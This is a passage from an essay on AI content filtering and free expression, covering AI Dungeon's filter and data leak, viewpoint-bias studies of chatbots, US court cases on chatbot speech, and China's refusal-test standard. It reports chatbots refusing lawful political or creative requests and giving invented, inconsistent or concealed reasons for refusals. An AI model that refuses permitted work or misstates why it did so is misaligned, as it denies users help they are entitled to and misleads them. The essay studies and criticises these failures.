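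Mill accepted stricter rules for goods that people can use against others. He opposed demanding a doctor's certificate for every purchase of poison, because poisons have innocent uses. He would have let the law require a warning label and a register with the buyer's name, address and purpose. Anthropic's verification program for life scientists resembles this register, and both require legitimate users to give up some privacy.

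### Private fiction and AI Dungeon

The liberty argument is particularly strong for private fiction, which may never have a reader other than its author. AI Dungeon, a game in which players type an action and a language model continues the story, became an early test. The Utah company Latitude launched the game in December 2019 using OpenAI's technology (Simonite, 2021, *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker*).

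In 2021 a monitoring system revealed that some players were getting AI Dungeon to generate sexual stories about children. OpenAI told Latitude to act, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a statement quoted in the AI Incident Database that this was not a difficult moderation decision. Latitude agreed with the ban. AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* explains that the company feared OpenAI would shut the game down unless it either built its own filter quickly or adopted OpenAI's, which would have excluded sex and fantasy violence altogether.

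Latitude rushed out the filter as a test without telling players, and it flagged harmless text. TechSpot's *Machine learning text adventure AI Dungeon now censored* reports that it flagged the sentence "I turn on my 8-year-old laptop", presumably because it detected an age without checking what the age referred to.

Players then learned that people might read what the filter flagged. Latitude confirmed in Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community in Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* that it reviewed flagged content to improve the filter, enforce its rules and comply with the law. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) says that moderators did read private content. Many players had written sexual stories involving only adults, assuming that nobody else would see them.

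On 27 May 2021, Latitude learned that someone had posted about 100 excerpts from players' stories on the message board 4chan. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to Taskup, a company used by a contractor that labelled data for OpenAI. Latitude had never hired Taskup, and players had no practical way of knowing it existed.

Almost anyone can object to what happened without defending the banned stories. A player with an innocent story could lose both the next scene and their privacy. The loss of privacy was probably worse, because it could not be undone once a stranger had read the earlier scenes, whereas the player could still write the missing one.

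In August 2021 Latitude announced a new approach it had agreed on with OpenAI. When OpenAI's filter flagged a request, Latitude's own models would continue the story, so players would no longer have to stop. Latitude could set a more permissive rule because it ran those models itself.

AI Dungeon's developer now says it never moderates unpublished single-player stories. A narrow filter still stops the model from producing content that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children, but a player who triggers it faces no penalty or human review. The game generates several possible continuations and delivers one that passes, so the player may not notice the filter. Because staff never read flagged stories, they cannot use them to correct the filter's mistakes, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff for private fiction.

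### Uneven treatment of political views

A filter can also restrict liberty by favoring one side of an argument. Researchers can test for this *viewpoint bias* by changing only the side or the politician's name in a prompt and comparing the replies.

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, has compared chatbots since 2024. Its first comparison, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, found that most chatbots refused more than 40% of its prompts and would often support only one side. For example, most would write a post in favour of transgender women competing in women's sports, but none would write one against it. The think tank described its evidence of bias as anecdotal.

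For the October 2025 edition, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) gave each of eight models 64 lawful but controversial prompts, on subjects such as abortion, colonialism and university diversity policies. They combined the results with scores for the companies' rules, openness, transparency and other practices.

| Model | Prompt test (out of 16) | Terms and policies (out of 16) | Overall score |
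|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 16.0 | 11 | 65.2% |
| GPT-5 | 12.8 | 4 | 60.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.7 | 7 | 58.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.6 | 4 | 58.4% |
| Llama 4 | 15.2 | 3 | 57.9% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 15.2 | 4 | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.8 | 3 | 31.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 8.5 | 2 | 21.9% |

The overall score is a poor guide to what a user can get from a model. Mistral's model did as well as Meta's Llama 4 on the prompts but came sixth overall, partly because Mistral had published no commitment to free speech. DeepSeek's model matched GPT-5 on the prompts but received about half GPT-5's overall score. xAI came first with no rule against hate speech in its terms, which is an advantage only if one thinks such a rule is unnecessary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced the models tested.

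According to The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies*, outright refusals of such prompts had become rare by 2025. A few models instead gave arguments against the position the user had asked them to defend. All the models except DeepSeek's were also more willing to give an argument in the abstract than to write it as a social media post. This distinction makes sense if the worry is mass-produced propaganda, but it also affects someone who wants help with a single post about abortion.

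The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) found that some of the most widely used models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI were significantly less likely to criticize governments that restrict free expression. Claude's pamphlets were one example. The study was the first evaluation of language models by the board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions.

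It is uncertain why models most often refuse to criticize the rulers who tolerate criticism least. Countries that punish criticism of their rulers publish less of it, so a model may have fewer examples to learn from. That cannot fully explain why a model would refuse to criticize China's leader in English, since people often criticize him in that language. Training that makes a model cautious about local law could have the same effect, even if nobody intended the caution to extend to places where the law doesn't apply.

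### Whether American law protects chatbot output

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restrains the government, so a provider does not violate it by blocking a completion. It becomes relevant when a state orders a block or holds a company liable for what its chatbot wrote. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) is tracking bills in 14 states that would criminalize some AI depictions of politicians. If chatbot output is protected speech, a state usually needs a very strong reason to restrict it based on its content, but it can regulate the output much more freely if it is only a product.

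In the best-known case, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had talked extensively with one of its chatbots. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", as the Free Speech Center reports. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The two rulings are hard to reconcile, because that right helps the company only if the output is speech.

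Garcia argued that words are speech only if they express what a human being means to communicate. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* describes her use of a 1983 decision about Blackie, a cat whose owners charged people to hear him talk. The court saw no need for the owners to assert Blackie's rights, since "Blackie can clearly speak for himself". Character Technologies called the comparison misplaced. Its better argument is that listeners have rights regardless of the speaker's status. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down restrictions on foreign communist propaganda sent by mail because they burdened the rights of the Americans receiving it.

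FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls Conway's analysis cursory and points out that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. *The Listener's First Amendment* stresses that she left open whether the output was protected. She allowed claims of defective design and failure to warn, treating the app as a product for that purpose. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her order. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* describes three more lawsuits, brought by the families of girls aged 12 to 14, that raise much the same question.

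Other courts have been more willing to treat chatbot output as speech. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment* contrasts Conway's order with a Georgia ruling that suggested chatbot output could be expressive. In Robby Starbuck's case against Google, the Delaware judge applied the actual malice requirement, which comes from the First Amendment, and so gave Google's chatbot at least one of the protections that newspapers have.

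The First Amendment may also protect the decision to block. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a social network expresses itself when it chooses which posts to show. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether this would still be true if the owners left a language model to determine which posts were hateful and remove them. The same question applies to output filters. If filtering is also expression, a law that forced chatbots to answer every lawful question would face a serious constitutional challenge.

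### China's keyword lists and refusal tests

China's national standard *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025, lists 31 risks. Western providers restrict some of these too, such as discrimination, pornography and violations of privacy, but the list also includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and "harming the national image".

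An appendix describes how to test whether a service complies:

| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| Keywords | At least 10,000, updated at least weekly |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 in the test bank, with at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 in the test bank, with at most 5% refused |
| Generated content free of all 31 risks | At least 90% |

For the refusal tests, assessors draw at least 300 questions from each bank. With exactly 300, a service can answer up to 15 forbidden questions and refuse up to 15 permitted ones and still pass. The keywords must include at least 200 for each of the eight political risks and 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums account for only 2,500 of the 10,000 keywords, so the company has considerable freedom in choosing the rest.

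Besides serving users, the limit on unnecessary refusals prevents a company from complying by making its chatbot avoid politics. The questions a model should answer include ones about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, and the chatbot has to answer them without harming the national image. An evaluation that counted only refusals would miss this control over what the answers say.

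The test figures are formally "for reference", except the 90% requirement, which also appears in the main text. The standard is only recommended, but it supports the registration process for public services that can shape opinion, so companies have good reason to follow it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts while companies compete intensely and update their models quickly.

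Slides by Censored Planet, a research group that measures internet censorship, describe a test that put 80 questions to five Chinese chatbots in three languages. When asked about mass surveillance in China, one chatbot replied that the subject was beyond its "current scope" and suggested talking about something else. The reply did not tell the user that the state's rules may have been the reason.

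Such rules can also affect people outside China. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen through a Google service. It scored 8.5 points out of 16, so it probably answered only about half the prompts. Alibaba was not running the model, so the refusals probably came from the model's training and not from a filter on Alibaba's service. A developer in Brazil who builds a product on the same model could pass these refusals on to users without knowing it.

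### Conditions for legitimate blocking

A provider can have a good reason to block something and still do it unfairly. It should publish its rules, tell users when it has blocked something and why, let them appeal, and leave some choices to them.

Gao and colleagues at the University of Chicago studied how well companies did this. In late 2024 they read the policies of 14 American tools for generating text or images, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Midjourney. They also collected 1,123 Reddit posts about moderation and creative work, with 33,465 comments, and analysed 130 posts in detail. People who post on Reddit about a block are usually annoyed by it, and many of these posts concern images, so the study is better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often it happens.

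Only one of the 14 tools, the image site CivitAI, listed all its rules on forbidden content in one place. The others spread theirs across terms of service, help pages and FAQs. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues judged the wording of these rules by international human rights law, which requires a restriction on speech to be clear, serve a legitimate aim and be no wider than necessary. This law does not bind companies, but it gives providers in different countries a common standard. Seven of the eight companies had rules on hate speech, and only Mistral's fully specified the protected groups. None of the seven clearly stated the aim of its rules. OpenAI's Model Spec was much more specific than its terms of service, but users have to know it exists.

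Gao and colleagues recommend publishing complete lists of banned words. This would help the user who could not get a portrait, apparently because the filter treated "headshot" as a reference to a shooting. It would also help people evade the filter, and a list of blocked names would draw attention to the people it was meant to protect. A provider can instead publish a rule against helping with nerve gas without revealing every term its filter checks for.

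**Notice and reasons.** Users cannot object to a block they don't know about, which was one complaint about the hidden weakening of Fable 5's answers. A notice without a useful explanation is not much better. Users of five of the six tools discussed on Reddit complained that explanations were generic or made no sense. When one user asked ChatGPT why a pencil sketch of foxes had been censored, it replied that it did not know. This answer was accurate, because a model normally has no information about why a separate filter acted, but a model may also invent a reason. The provider should therefore display the category the filter recorded.

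The reasons a model gives for refusing can also be unreliable. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that models gave inconsistent reasons for refusing similar material, most of it from Wikipedia. In *An Export We Don't Want*, the Oversight Board asks companies to disclose when legal restrictions or government pressure have probably influenced an answer. If a model refuses the pamphlet because of Thai law, the woman in Ohio should be told, since that law does not apply to her.

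Only five of the 14 tools clearly described an appeal outside the courts, and most of these appeals covered suspended accounts, not blocked text. One user waited five months to recover an OpenAI account. The image tool DreamStudio told people who were unhappy with a blurred picture to try another prompt. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of 40 social platforms, found that only Reddit and X mentioned appeals when discussing how they moderate generated content.

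Human review of every wrong block would be expensive, but few users would ask for it. In the earlier example, a filter wrongly blocked 9,990 out of a million replies. If one in 100 of those users appealed and each review took five minutes, the reviews would take about eight hours. At a billion replies a day, the provider would need about 1,000 reviewers, and more if people also appealed against correct blocks. A larger model could handle the easy cases first. Reviewers would still have to read users' text, as at AI Dungeon, but here the users would have requested the review.

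Reversing one block does not help the next person who makes the same request. Amer and colleagues therefore want providers to name people with the information, time and authority to revise a rule or suspend its use. An employee who can only approve or reject individual cases does not meet that standard.

Gao and colleagues suggest letting users adjust filters for different tasks, so that a horror writer could allow gore while working on a novel and block it otherwise. They would limit this to people with no record of misuse and add parental controls. Mill's distinction gives a good rule for which settings to offer. Adults should be able to decide whether to read swearing, gore or erotica, because it mainly affects the reader, but no setting should let a user turn off protection for somebody else's home address.
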